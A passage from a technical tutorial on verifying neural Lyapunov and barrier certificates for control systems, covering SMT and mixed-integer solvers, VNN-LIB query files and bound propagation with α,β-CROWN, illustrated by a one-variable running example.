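The search covers the whole box, even though the conditions concern only the certified set. Yang, Dai and colleagues explain that many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and mixed-integer solvers, do not directly accept a set whose shape depends on a network. The solution is to make membership of the set part of the property. "If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x⁺) ≤ 0" is equivalent to

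V(x) > 0 or V(x⁺) ≤ 0,

which must hold at every state in the box. States outside the certified set satisfy the first alternative automatically.

A verifier can rely on different alternatives in different parts of the box. Under the two-sided controller, splitting the box into three pieces is enough. Between −1.1 and 1.1, V(x⁺) is at most −0.12, so the second alternative holds. On the two outer pieces, V(x) is at least 0.1, so the first alternative holds.

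*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) follows the older procedure of checking that a Lyapunov function decreases over a whole region. Another drawback of this procedure, according to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, is that it is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

A weak actuator shows why. Suppose the control in the running example must lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so that the two-sided controller outputs −0.4x only while |x| ≤ 0.75 and pushes with its full strength of 0.3 beyond that. With W(x) = |x|, every step from a state with |x| < 1 reduces W by at least 10 percent, so the set where W < 1 is a valid region of attraction. But at x = 2 the next state is 2.1, and W rises. Retraining the controller would not help, because no allowed control does better there. A check of the decrease over [−2, 2] would reject this certificate because of a state that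 it never claimed to cover. The either-or condition accepts it:

W(x) ≥ 1, or both W(x⁺) ≤ 0.9·W(x) and x⁺ is in the box.

With more state variables, "x⁺ is in the box" becomes two inequalities per variable. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the Lyapunov condition splits into 13 either-or conditions, one for the decrease and twelve for the sides of the box. All 13 must hold, so a state that breaks any one of them is a counterexample.

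### How these queries differ from image queries

Much of the work on neural network verification concerns image classifiers, where a typical query is whether any small change to the pixels of one photograph can change the predicted label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists image benchmarks with 3,072 to about 150,000 inputs. The certificate benchmarks in the same competition have two to six inputs, one for each state variable.

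The image queries cover a much smaller part of the input space than the certificate queries. In one of them, each pixel value may change by only 1/255 of its full range, whereas a certificate query lets every state variable take any value in its range. Yang and colleagues argue that certificate queries are in some sense harder for this reason, despite their smaller networks. Many more ReLU units switch on or off over the whole state space than in a small neighbourhood, where many stay fixed and the network is close to linear. However, having few inputs makes it practical to divide the box. Cutting each of six ranges into ten parts gives a million small boxes, while cutting each of 3,072 ranges in half gives 2^3,072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

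Partial verification is also less useful for a certificate than for an image classifier. Ladner and colleagues report a classifier with a certified accuracy of 66 percent, which is useful because each image is a separate case. A certificate proved on 66 percent of the box gives no guarantee by itself, because the system may move from the proved part into the unproved part.

An image query usually concerns one network, while a certificate query joins several functions. Yang and colleagues use value and dynamics networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The joined network for forward invariance contains the value network twice and the dynamics network once, so it has at least 192 ReLU units. A disturbance such as wind also adds inputs, because the query must then cover every state combined with every disturbance in a given range.

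### Dynamics with curves in them

The running example has piecewise linear dynamics, but most machines do not. A pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, and a drone's depends on its thrust multiplied by the cosine of its tilt.

Some solvers, including the SMT solver dReal, accept such formulas as they are. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses dReal alongside α,β-CROWN to verify neural Lyapunov functions.

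α,β-CROWN takes another approach. It keeps the exact formula in the graph and encloses each nonlinear operation between linear bounds. For an angle θ between 0 and 1 radian, sin θ is at least 0.84θ and at most θ. At θ = 0.5, this gives a range from 0.42 to 0.5 around the true value of 0.48. A product xy with both factors between 0 and 1 is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and it is at most x and at most y. At x = y = 0.5, where xy = 0.25, the bounds are 0 and 0.5. Halving both ranges to [0.25, 0.75] changes the bounds at that point to 0.1875 and 0.3125, which makes the gap four times smaller. A property proved for everything between the bounds also holds for the exact dynamics, but if the bounds are too far apart, the verifier may fail to prove a property that is true.

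Yang and colleagues instead replace curved dynamics with a trained ReLU network that predicts how much the state changes in one step, and they replace curved state constraints with a smaller network. Everything in the query is then piecewise linear, as their mixed-integer solver requires. LSNC-ReLU, a Lyapunov benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, also replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network. A proof obtained this way applies to the trained approximation, which can differ from the original equations.

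### Continuous time

In continuous time, the graph must compute V̇(x) instead of V(x⁺), which requires the gradient of V. As Li and colleagues describe, the verifier adds this gradient to the graph by working backwards from the output and using the chain rule to add nodes for the derivative of each operation. It can then bound the gradient like any other quantity in the graph.

The barrier condition becomes "V(x) > 0 or V̇(x) + αV(x) ≤ 0". In the continuous version of the running example, with V(x) = x² − 1, α = 2 and the one-sided controller, the state x = −0.95 violates this condition because V = −0.0975 is not positive and V̇ + αV = 0.361 + 2(−0.0975) = 0.166 is greater than zero.

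Checking the condition on a control barrier function would also require a search for an allowed control, but the corner check described earlier replaces that search. A counterexample is then a state in the certified set where every corner fails the condition.

Part of the proof can also take place outside the verifier. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* uses a mathematical bound on the dynamics near the target state, where the margin in the Lyapunov condition vanishes, so the solver only has to check the surrounding shell and the edge of the box.

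### What the answers mean

A verifier returns one of three answers. *Proved* means no state in the box gives a forbidden output. *Falsified* means the verifier has found a state that does. *Unknown* means it has established neither, usually because it ran out of time. An unknown result is not even weak evidence of safety, because a counterexample may lie in the part of the box the verifier could not settle.

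A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A single calculation of bounds can be sound but incomplete, because loose bounds may leave a true property undecided.

Yang and colleagues' method searches for counterexamples with V(x⁺) ≥ 0 instead of V(x⁺) > 0, because mixed-integer linear programs do not allow strict inequalities. Suppose a closed loop never moves, so that x⁺ = x. The certificate V(x) = |x| − 1 is then valid, but the search returns x = 1 as a false alarm, because V(x) and V(x⁺) are both zero there. The method therefore loses some completeness, but it remains sound because the wider search still includes every real counterexample.

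When a verifier falsifies a property, users can easily check the result by running the joined network on the reported state. There is no equally simple test when it proves a property, so users have to trust the verifier or have it produce a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### The file formats

Most verifiers read a query from two files. One file stores the network's structure and weights in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. ONNX does not fix the order of arithmetic operations, so the same file can give slightly different results on different computers (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025). The verifiers in the competition are meant to avoid this by reasoning about real numbers.

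The property is in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. In the competition, a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means that the property is proved. For the joined network of the running example, where X is the state and Y the pair of outputs, the constraints in version 2.0 are:

```
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
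(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
(assert (> Y[1] 0.0))
```

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network with one input array and one output array, so users had to merge everything else into the ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged file is not the one that runs on the machine, and that merging prevents a solver from reusing results about one copy of a network for another. Version 1.0 also had no precise grammar, and solvers accepted incompatible variants of it.

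Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* announced the new version in December 2025. A query can now contain several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and refer to values inside a network. It can state that two networks are the same file, or that they share a structure but have different weights. It also specifies the type of number. Declaring the type "real" lets a solver ignore rounding, but Roy and colleagues stress that the answer may then be wrong for the network as a computer runs it.

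These features allow the forward invariance query to be written without joining the networks into one. The query declares one network for V at the current state, one for the controller, and one for V at the next state, with the third declared equal to the first. Constraints set the controller's input to x and the third network's input to 1.2x + u. The query then has three formal inputs, but only x is free, so a solver has a larger space to search unless it uses the equalities to eliminate the other two.

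Other certificates still need some merging. Constraints in version 2.0 support addition, subtraction and multiplication but not sine, so a pendulum's dynamics must remain inside an ONNX file. The language also cannot refer to a network's derivatives, so a continuous-time query in this format needs the gradient of V built into the network file. Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add derivatives. The competition's main certificate benchmark, cersyve, still supplies its certificates, controllers and dynamics as networks that are already merged.

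## Checking with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

General-purpose SMT and mixed-integer solvers can answer a verification query by searching for a state that breaks the condition. SMT solvers work on logical formulas containing arithmetic, while mixed-integer solvers work on linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### How an SMT solver searches

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The simplest version of the problem involves only logic, not numbers. Edwards and colleagues give an example equivalent to "(p or q) and (not p or not r)", which is true if p and q are true and r is false. In an SMT problem, the basic statements can also be about numbers, such as x ≤ 1. One part of the solver chooses which statements to make true, and another part checks whether any numbers satisfy them all. If none do, the solver rules out that combination and tries another.

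A ReLU fits this scheme because it is an either-or statement: either x ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) = x, or x < 0 and ReLU(x) = 0. In the forward invariance query for V(x) = |x| − 1 and the one-sided controller, the solver might first choose x ≥ 0. The next state is then 0.8x, and the query requires both x ≤ 1 and 0.8x > 1. No number satisfies both, so the solver tries x < 0. The next state is now 1.2x, and the requirements become −x ≤ 1 and −1.2x > 1. Every x with −1 ≤ x < −5/6 satisfies them, and the solver returns one of these states as a counterexample. Under the two-sided controller, the next state for x < 0 is 0.8x, so the last requirement is −0.8x > 1, which contradicts −x ≤ 1. Neither case has a solution, so forward invariance holds.

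The arithmetic in this example is linear, but many certificates contain squares or tanh functions, and many machines have sines in their dynamics. The solver must therefore handle nonlinear functions. The two most common solvers in this field, Z3 and dReal, do this differently.

### Z3, dReal and the tolerance

Z3 handles polynomials exactly. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), by Ren, Xue and colleagues, explains that Z3 can use cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This method divides the state space into finitely many cells in which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied. Z3 is therefore both sound and complete for polynomial systems. However, the number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

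dReal also accepts functions such as sine, exponential and tanh. It computes the range of each expression over a box of states, discards the box if the formula cannot hold there, and otherwise cuts the box into smaller ones. If a formula is only just false, this cutting could go on forever, so the user sets a tolerance δ at which dReal stops. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, defined what such a solver guarantees. It gives one of two answers:

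- *Unsatisfiable*: the formula has no solution. This is a proof, whatever the value of δ.
- *δ-satisfiable*: a weakened formula, whose inequalities may be off by up to δ, has a solution. The original formula may have none.

The running example shows how a valid certificate can produce a spurious counterexample. Under the two-sided controller, a state satisfies the weakened query if |x| ≤ 1 + δ and 0.8|x| > 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, |x| would have to be at most 1.01 and greater than 1.2375, so dReal can only return "unsatisfiable". With δ = 0.2, the state x = 1.1 satisfies the weakened query, and dReal may report it as a counterexample. The weakened query becomes satisfiable when δ exceeds 1/9. A certificate that meets its conditions by a wide margin is therefore easier to prove than one that barely meets them.

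Users can test a reported state in the original formula. If the state does not violate the condition, they can try a smaller δ, but whether the condition holds remains unknown until dReal returns "unsatisfiable".

At the target of a Lyapunov function, this problem occurs for every δ, because W and its rate of change are both zero there and the target therefore always satisfies the weakened formula. Edwards and colleagues exclude a very small region around the target for this reason when they use dReal, but not when they use Z3.

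*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) notes that dReal can also produce a logical proof of its answer, which a separate theorem prover can check.

### Neural Lyapunov Control and Fossil

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used dReal to verify neural Lyapunov functions for continuous-time systems. Their query asks for a state where

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, and either W(x) ≤ 0 or Ẇ(x) ≥ 0.

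The first condition leaves out a small ball around the target, and the rest describes a violation. Chang and colleagues added each state that dReal returned to the training data, as a later section describes. Their Lyapunov functions were networks with two layers of tanh units; they ruled out ReLU because the query contains a derivative. The controllers they trained alongside these networks were almost always linear. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) later used neural networks for both the controller and the Lyapunov function.

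| System | State variables | Training time (s) | dReal time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |

The results for the two larger systems are weaker than they appear in the table. Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the Lyapunov conditions for both, because dReal otherwise ran into numerical problems. dReal therefore proved weaker conditions than the definition of a Lyapunov function requires.

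Fossil turned the same approach into a general tool. Its first version, from 2021, produced Lyapunov and barrier functions for continuous-time systems but did not design controllers. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added controller training, support for some discrete-time systems, and several properties that combine reaching a goal with avoiding danger. Users can choose Z3, dReal or CVC5 as the solver.

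Edwards and colleagues ran Fossil 2.0 ten times on each of their benchmarks. Most of the certificates had one hidden layer, and no layer had more than 16 units. The average time for a successful run, including training, ranged from 0.16 to 52 seconds. On most benchmarks at least nine of the ten runs succeeded, and the lowest success rate was 50 percent. Fossil 2.0 was also faster than its predecessor. On one safety problem with two layers of ten sigmoid units, the average time fell from 102 to 14 seconds.

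All but one of these systems had two or three state variables. The exception had eight, but its certificate used only linear units, so the whole network was a linear function. Yang and colleagues also point out that in the larger systems in this line of work, the state variables are successive derivatives of one quantity. They therefore do not count these special cases as evidence that the method scales to ordinary machines.

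The solver can take up most of the running time even with three variables. On one region-of-attraction problem, the average run took 39 seconds, including 0.03 seconds of training. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that SMT solving for nonlinear arithmetic does not scale well with the number of variables, and they suggest replacing it with other verifiers.

Later tools tried to rely less on the solver. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2025), built certificates from sines and cosines and reported better results than Fossil 2.0. They still used dReal, but it returned only one counterexample at a time, and training could go through many rounds without success. After a set number of rounds, such as ten, their tool switches to a check based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast a function can change. If a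 condition holds with a margin of at least Lε at the sample states, and every state is within ε of a sample, the condition holds everywhere. This check avoids the SMT solver, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Bound propagation, covered in the next section, has since overtaken SMT solvers for checking neural certificates. Vertovec and colleagues replaced the nonlinear functions with linear upper and lower bounds, which outperformed existing SMT-based tools and worked on significantly larger networks. dReal is still useful for small problems with nonlinear functions, including those that some of the methods below produce by dividing up a larger problem.

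### A ReLU with an on-off variable

A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain the function max(0, y), but it can represent it with linear constraints and one variable that must be 0 or 1. Let y be the input to a ReLU unit, after weighting and adding, and let z be its output. Suppose that y is known to lie between L and H, where L is negative and H is positive. These are the *pre-activation bounds*. The encoding, which Yang and colleagues take from earlier work on image classifiers, is:

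- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y
- z ≤ H·q
- z ≤ y − L·(1 − q)
- q is 0 or 1

If q = 1, the unit is on and the last inequality becomes z ≤ y, which together with z ≥ y gives z = y. If q = 0, the unit is off. Then z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 give z = 0, and z ≥ y allows this only if y is zero or negative. The bounds keep the constraint for the inactive case from excluding a legitimate value. If they show that y is always positive or always negative, the unit is always on or always off and needs no on-off variable. Yang and colleagues compute the bounds by bound propagation before the solver starts.

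The forward invariance query for the running example has four ReLU units:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), r = ReLU(x⁺), s = ReLU(−x⁺).

For the first unit, x lies between −2 and 2, so the constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ 2q and a ≤ x + 2(1 − q). The other three have the same form, each with its own bounds and on-off variable. Under the one-sided controller, the program also contains x⁺ = 0.8a − 1.2b, which lies between −2.4 and 1.6. Two more constraints describe the forbidden outputs:

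a + b − 1 ≤ 0 and r + s − 1 ≥ 0.

If b and s are on and the other two units are off, then x is negative, b = −x and s = −1.2x. The output constraints become x ≥ −1 and x ≤ −5/6, so the solver finds a counterexample in that interval. If a and r are on instead, x would have to be at most 1 and at least 1.25, which is impossible. Under the two-sided controller, the negative case is impossible too, because x would have to be at least −1 and at most −1.25. The solver then reports that the program has no solution, and the certificate passes.

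### How many activation patterns there are

A network with N on-off variables has up to 2^N activation patterns. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the joined network for forward invariance has at least 128 ReLU units, even when the dynamics are linear and need no network of their own. Since 2^128 has 39 digits, a solver could never try every pattern.

A mixed-integer solver uses branch-and-bound to avoid checking most combinations of on-off values. The solver first lets every on-off variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed program has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable, fixes it at 0 in one copy of the problem and at 1 in another, and repeats the process on each copy.

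The relaxed program has a solution at x = 0 under the two-sided controller. With the on-off variables for r and s at one half, both units can output 0.8 even though their input is zero, so the relaxation gives V(x⁺) = 0.6. The solver therefore has to split on these two variables. Once each is 0 or 1, r + s equals |x⁺|, which is at most 0.8 because a + b is at most 1. This contradicts r + s ≥ 1 in all four cases. The solver doesn't need to fix the on-off variables for a and b, so it examines four cases instead of 16.

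Many patterns also correspond to no state. In the running example, only two of the 16 patterns occur away from x = 0, one for positive x and one for negative x. In general, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. With two state variables, these boundaries are lines, and 32 lines divide the plane into at most 529 regions, although 32 on-off variables have more than four billion combinations. With six state variables, the limit for the same 32 units rises to about 1.1 million regions. This is one reason the number of state variables matters so much, even when the network stays the same size.

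The system's dynamics also affect solving time, because a network that approximates them adds its own units to the problem. On Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, the final proof took 5.5 seconds for a robot arm with six state variables and linear dynamics. It took 172 seconds for a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables and nonlinear dynamics, and 312 seconds for a robot dog with five variables. Yang and colleagues had trained these networks to have fewer linear pieces, using a technique covered in a later section. Without it, they report, a fairly small network for a four-variable system can take more than two hours to verify.

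### The cost of inexact inequalities

The mixed-integer query uses V(x⁺) ≥ 0 instead of V(x⁺) > 0, which can cause a false alarm for a valid certificate. When the certificate is false, the solver can also return a state that is not a real counterexample. Under the one-sided controller, the solutions run from x = −1 to x = −5/6, and solvers often return an endpoint. At x = −5/6, the next state is −1, where V is zero, so this state does not break forward invariance. Maximising V(x⁺) avoids the problem, because the solver then returns x = −1, where V(x⁺) is 0.2. Yang and colleagues mention this option but leave it out to keep the problem simpler, since they have no preference among counterexamples.

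Numerical solvers such as Gurobi, which Yang and colleagues use as their example, also accept constraints that are violated by a very small amount. A certificate therefore passes only if V(x⁺) stays below zero by more than the solver's tolerance. The margin in the running example is 0.2, so the tolerance makes no difference there, but it can matter for a trained network whose certified set is as large as possible. Further training that slightly shrinks the set usually creates the necessary margin.

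Loose pre-activation bounds increase the error caused by a solver's integer tolerance. If a solver treats q = 0.00001 as zero, the constraint z ≤ H·q allows a unit that should be off to output as much as 0.00001·H. This limit is 0.00002 when H is 2 and 0.01 when H is 1,000.

Like the non-strict inequality, these tolerances make the check incomplete but not unsound. However, the solver calculates with floating-point numbers, and rounding can in principle make it discard a real counterexample. A "no solution" result from such a solver is therefore strong evidence, but not as strict a proof as an exact calculation.

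### Checking the boundary piece by piece

A mixed-integer solver needs piecewise-linear dynamics. If the certificate is a ReLU network but the dynamics are nonlinear, a verifier can divide the certificate into its linear pieces and use the exact dynamics on each one. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for continuous-time systems. Nagumo's theorem makes it practical because forward invariance depends only on the boundary V(x) = 0, so the verifier can ignore every piece that does not touch it.

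On a single piece, the gradient of V is constant, so the usual condition applies: some allowed control must give V̇ ≤ 0 wherever V = 0. At a kink, where two or more pieces meet, there is no single gradient. Such points make up a vanishingly small part of the boundary, but Zhang and colleagues show that a verifier cannot ignore them. Their example has two state variables and an unlimited control u:

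ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, with V(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1.

The certified set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. On each of the four sides, changing u changes V̇, and u has no limits, so some control makes V̇ negative and every piece passes. But at the top corner, (0, 1), ẋ₂ is 5 whatever the control, so the system moves up and out of the diamond. The side to the right of the corner requires u ≤ −5 and the side to the left requires u ≥ 5, so no control satisfies both.

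The general form of Nagumo's theorem covers corners. It requires the velocity at every boundary point to lie in the *tangent cone*, which is roughly the set of directions that do not immediately lead out of the set. At the top of the diamond, these are the directions that go down at least as fast as they go sideways. The velocity there is (u, 5), which points upward for every u, so it is never in the tangent cone.

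To apply this to a network, Zhang and colleagues require a control that, for at least one of the pieces meeting at the kink, stops V from rising on that piece without pushing the state out of it. At the top corner, staying on the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, which contradicts u ≤ −5, and the left-hand piece fails in the same way.

Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into boxes and use bounds on V to find those that may contain part of the boundary.
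2. In each of these boxes, list the activation patterns that may occur, and use linear programs to keep only those that meet V(x) = 0. Then list the places on the boundary where pieces meet.
3. For every piece and every meeting place, solve an optimisation problem that searches for a state where no allowed control works. Also check that the piece contains no boundary state that violates the state constraint.

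*SEEV* (2024), which builds on this method, calls a failure inside a piece a "hyperplane" counterexample and a failure at a kink a "hinge" counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with dReal and Z3. For a two-variable system and a network with one layer of 20 ReLU units, their method took 0.43 seconds and dReal took 0.36, while Z3 had not finished after three hours. With 64 units, dReal also failed to finish in three hours, while their method took two seconds. With 1,024 units, their method took less than two minutes.

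Adding a state variable had a much larger effect than adding units. A network with two layers of 64 units had 102 pieces on the boundary in the two-variable system and took 32 seconds to check. A network of the same shape for a three-variable system, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, had 6,545 pieces and took 3.3 hours. Listing the pieces took nearly all of that time, and the checks themselves took 18 seconds. The largest case, a spacecraft with six state variables and a network with three layers of 32 units, had 207,405 pieces and took 3.9 hours. However, a network with 16 units for an eight-variable system had only 37 pieces and took 35 seconds, so the time does not depend only on the number of variables.

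The method proves that each state has at least one safe control, without checking a particular controller. In one test, dReal rejected a certificate for the aircraft because V rose at a rate of 1.3 at one state under the controller used in training. Zhang and colleagues call this a false negative, since another control would have kept V from rising at that state. They are right if a safety filter will choose the control, but the rejection was correct if the original controller will fly the aircraft alone.

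### A simpler test for a fixed controller

The number of places where pieces meet can grow exponentially. If n pieces share a point, they form 2^n − 1 combinations, so ten pieces give 1,023. Ren and colleagues show that for a fixed closed loop, the verifier can skip these combinations and check only that V̇ ≤ 0 on the part of the boundary in each piece, including its edges, using that piece's own gradient.

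This works because the closed-loop velocity varies continuously with the state. If the velocity at a corner points outward across one of the sides, it also points outward at nearby states on that side, where there is no kink, so the check on that piece finds the violation. The checks missed the diamond example only because the control could be chosen separately at each state, which allowed u to jump from below −5 to above 5 at the corner, as a continuous controller cannot.

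The algorithm finds a first piece by taking one state inside the certified set and one outside, then repeatedly halving the segment between them to locate the boundary. From there it moves to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the whole boundary. This assumes the boundary is connected, since the search would not reach a separate part.

An optimiser first searches each piece for a state where V rises. Finding one shows that the certificate is false, but failing to find one proves nothing, because optimisers for nonlinear problems can get stuck at a local optimum. Ren and colleagues therefore pass the piece to dReal, and accept the certificate only if dReal returns "unsatisfiable" for every piece. For linear systems, a linear program gives the answer directly. Zhang and colleagues' method uses exact conditions but relies on nonlinear optimisation for its proofs, so a proof is valid only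 if the optimiser has found the global optimum every time.

Ren and colleagues tested both methods on 24 certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Their method proved 17 and falsified the other seven. The earlier method proved five, all for the two-variable system, and only on the assumption that its optimiser had succeeded. It returned "unknown" for 13 and crashed on the other six. Ren and colleagues describe their method as consistently faster, but on one certificate it took 205 seconds and the earlier method took 198.

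Their method still becomes slow as systems grow. With two layers of 96 units, it took 13 minutes for a two-variable system and 5.5 hours for a three-variable one. For the six-variable system, it took 8.6 hours with two layers of only 12 units.

### What each method accepts

Sum-of-squares programming, the older alternative, avoids this search through pieces. In the continuous-time version of the running example, V(x) = x² − 1 and the two-sided controller give −V̇ = 0.4x², which is a square, so V̇ is never positive. *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis* (Edwards, 2024) explains that the search for a polynomial Lyapunov function becomes a convex optimisation problem, which solvers can handle efficiently.

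The restriction to polynomials excludes networks with ReLU or tanh units, as well as dynamics with sines unless an engineer approximates or rewrites them. Chang and colleagues note that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Numerical errors are another weakness. In their experiments, the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's check only for the pendulum.

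| Method | Certificates | Dynamics | Where it slowed down or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | Polynomial or ReLU | Polynomial | No answer in 3 hours for 20 ReLU units and 2 state variables |
| dReal | Also tanh, sigmoid and similar units | Also sines and exponentials | No answer in 3 hours for 64 ReLU units and 2 variables |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU | Piecewise linear | Over 2 hours for a small network and 4 variables |
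| Piece by piece, Zhang and colleagues | ReLU | Nonlinear, with the control entering linearly | 3.9 hours for 96 units and 6 variables |
| Piece by piece, Ren and colleagues | ReLU and other piecewise linear units | Nonlinear, with a fixed controller | 8.6 hours for 24 units and 6 variables |
| Sum of squares | Polynomial | Polynomial | Cost rises steeply with degree and number of variables |

These times were measured on different systems and computers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Still, checking a single certificate with a few dozen units can take hours once a system has four to six state variables. A certificate often fails several times during training before it passes, and each failure adds another check. On the robot arm, Yang and colleagues ran the mixed-integer solver 15 times before it returned a proof.

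## Checking with bounds and subdivision

SMT and mixed-integer solvers determine exactly whether a certificate's conditions hold, but most of the state space does not require that precision. Under the two-sided controller, the state x = 0.1 moves to 0.08, far from the edge of the certified set, so a rough estimate is enough to rule out a violation. *Bound propagation* produces such estimates by taking a box of states and computing limits that a network's output cannot exceed anywhere in the box. If the limits are too loose to show whether the conditions hold, the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones and computes new limits for each. The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It grew out of CROWN, a bound propagation method that Huan Zhang and others published in 2018.

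### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest way to compute bounds is to pass intervals forward through the network. For the two-sided controller on the box [−1, 1], the units a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so x⁺ = 0.8a − 0.8b lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The next two units, r = ReLU(x⁺) and s = ReLU(−x⁺), then lie between 0 and 0.8, so V(x⁺) = r + s − 1 is at most 0.6. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, which requires V(x⁺) ≤ 0. The true maximum is −0.2, because r or s is always zero, but the interval calculation allows both to be 0.8 at the same time.

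Linear bounds keep track of how the units depend on each other. Suppose that a ReLU unit's input y has pre-activation bounds L and H. If the unit may be on or off, two straight lines enclose its output:

m·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ H·(y − L)/(H − L), for any slope m between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at (L, 0) and (H, H). The lower line passes through the kink at zero, and the verifier can set its slope. The α in the name α,β-CROWN refers to this slope.

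### The backward pass

To bound the output, the verifier starts at the last layer and works back towards x, replacing each ReLU unit with one of its lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line wherever the unit has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. If the output is F = Σ cⱼ·ReLU(yⱼ) and every unit may be on or off, this gives

F ≤ Σ [ max(cⱼ, 0)·Hⱼ(yⱼ − Lⱼ)/(Hⱼ − Lⱼ) + min(cⱼ, 0)·mⱼ·yⱼ ].

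Each yⱼ is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes that function, collects the terms and repeats the step. When it reaches the input, one linear bound remains:

F(x) ≤ p·x + q for every x in the box.

The right-hand side is largest when each state variable takes the upper end of its range if its coefficient in p is positive, and the lower end if it is negative. Swapping the two kinds of line gives a lower bound on F.

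The lines require limits L and H for every unit, and Li and colleagues explain that the tightest simple way to get them is to run the same backward pass for each unit's input. In the example, the first pass bounds x⁺ = 0.8a − 0.8b. On [−1, 1] the upper line for a is 0.5x + 0.5, and with slope 0 the lower line for b is 0. Hence x⁺ ≤ 0.4x + 0.4, which is at most 0.8, and by symmetry x⁺ is at least −0.8. The second pass bounds V(x⁺):

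r ≤ 0.5x⁺ + 0.4 and s ≤ −0.5x⁺ + 0.4, so V(x⁺) = r + s − 1 ≤ −0.2.

The two x⁺ terms cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum. Interval arithmetic gave 0.6 because it does not track that r and s depend on the same number.

Linear bounds are not always exact, and a poor choice of slope can make them much looser. With slope 1 instead of 0, the lower line for b is −x, and the first pass gives x⁺ ≤ 1.2x + 0.4, which allows values up to 1.6. α,β-CROWN can adjust the slopes to tighten the final bound. A single pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, so the verifier can repeat it on a very large number of boxes.

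### Halving the box

The forward invariance query covers the box [−2, 2], where every state must satisfy V(x) > 0 or V(x⁺) ≤ 0. A box passes if the bounds prove one of these alternatives for all its states. Otherwise, the verifier cuts the box in two. This is branch and bound, as in mixed-integer solvers, but it divides the range of a state variable instead of fixing an on-off variable.

For the two-sided controller, the full box fails because V(x) can be as low as −1 and V(x⁺) as high as 0.6. The first cut, at zero, produces two halves that are mirror images. The positive half goes as follows:

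| Box | Lowest V(x) | Highest V(x⁺) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1 | 0.6 | Split |
| 0 to 1 | −1 | −0.2 | Proved, V(x⁺) ≤ 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Split |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Split |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Proved, V(x) > 0 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0 | 0 | Proved, V(x⁺) ≤ 0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Proved, V(x) > 0 |

Four boxes cover the positive half, so eight cover [−2, 2], and the verifier examines 15 boxes in total. The smallest boxes are just outside the boundary of the certified set. The second alternative holds by a wide margin inside the set, and the first does far outside it. Between these regions, at |x| = 10/9, neither holds by more than 1/9.

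Every bound in the table is exact because no ReLU unit switches on or off within a box that lies on one side of zero. The verifier has to split the larger boxes only because no single alternative holds throughout each one. If the bounds were loose, it would also have to split boxes where one alternative holds throughout.

A certificate with a smaller margin needs more boxes. If the controller were u = −0.25x, so that x⁺ = 0.95x, the same procedure would need 14 boxes, the narrowest 1/32 wide. If the margin were zero somewhere, the halving might never end.

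With several state variables, the verifier must also decide which one to cut. The obvious rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues often prefer a rule that uses the linear bound as well, and cuts the variable for which

|pᵢ| × (width of the box in variable i)

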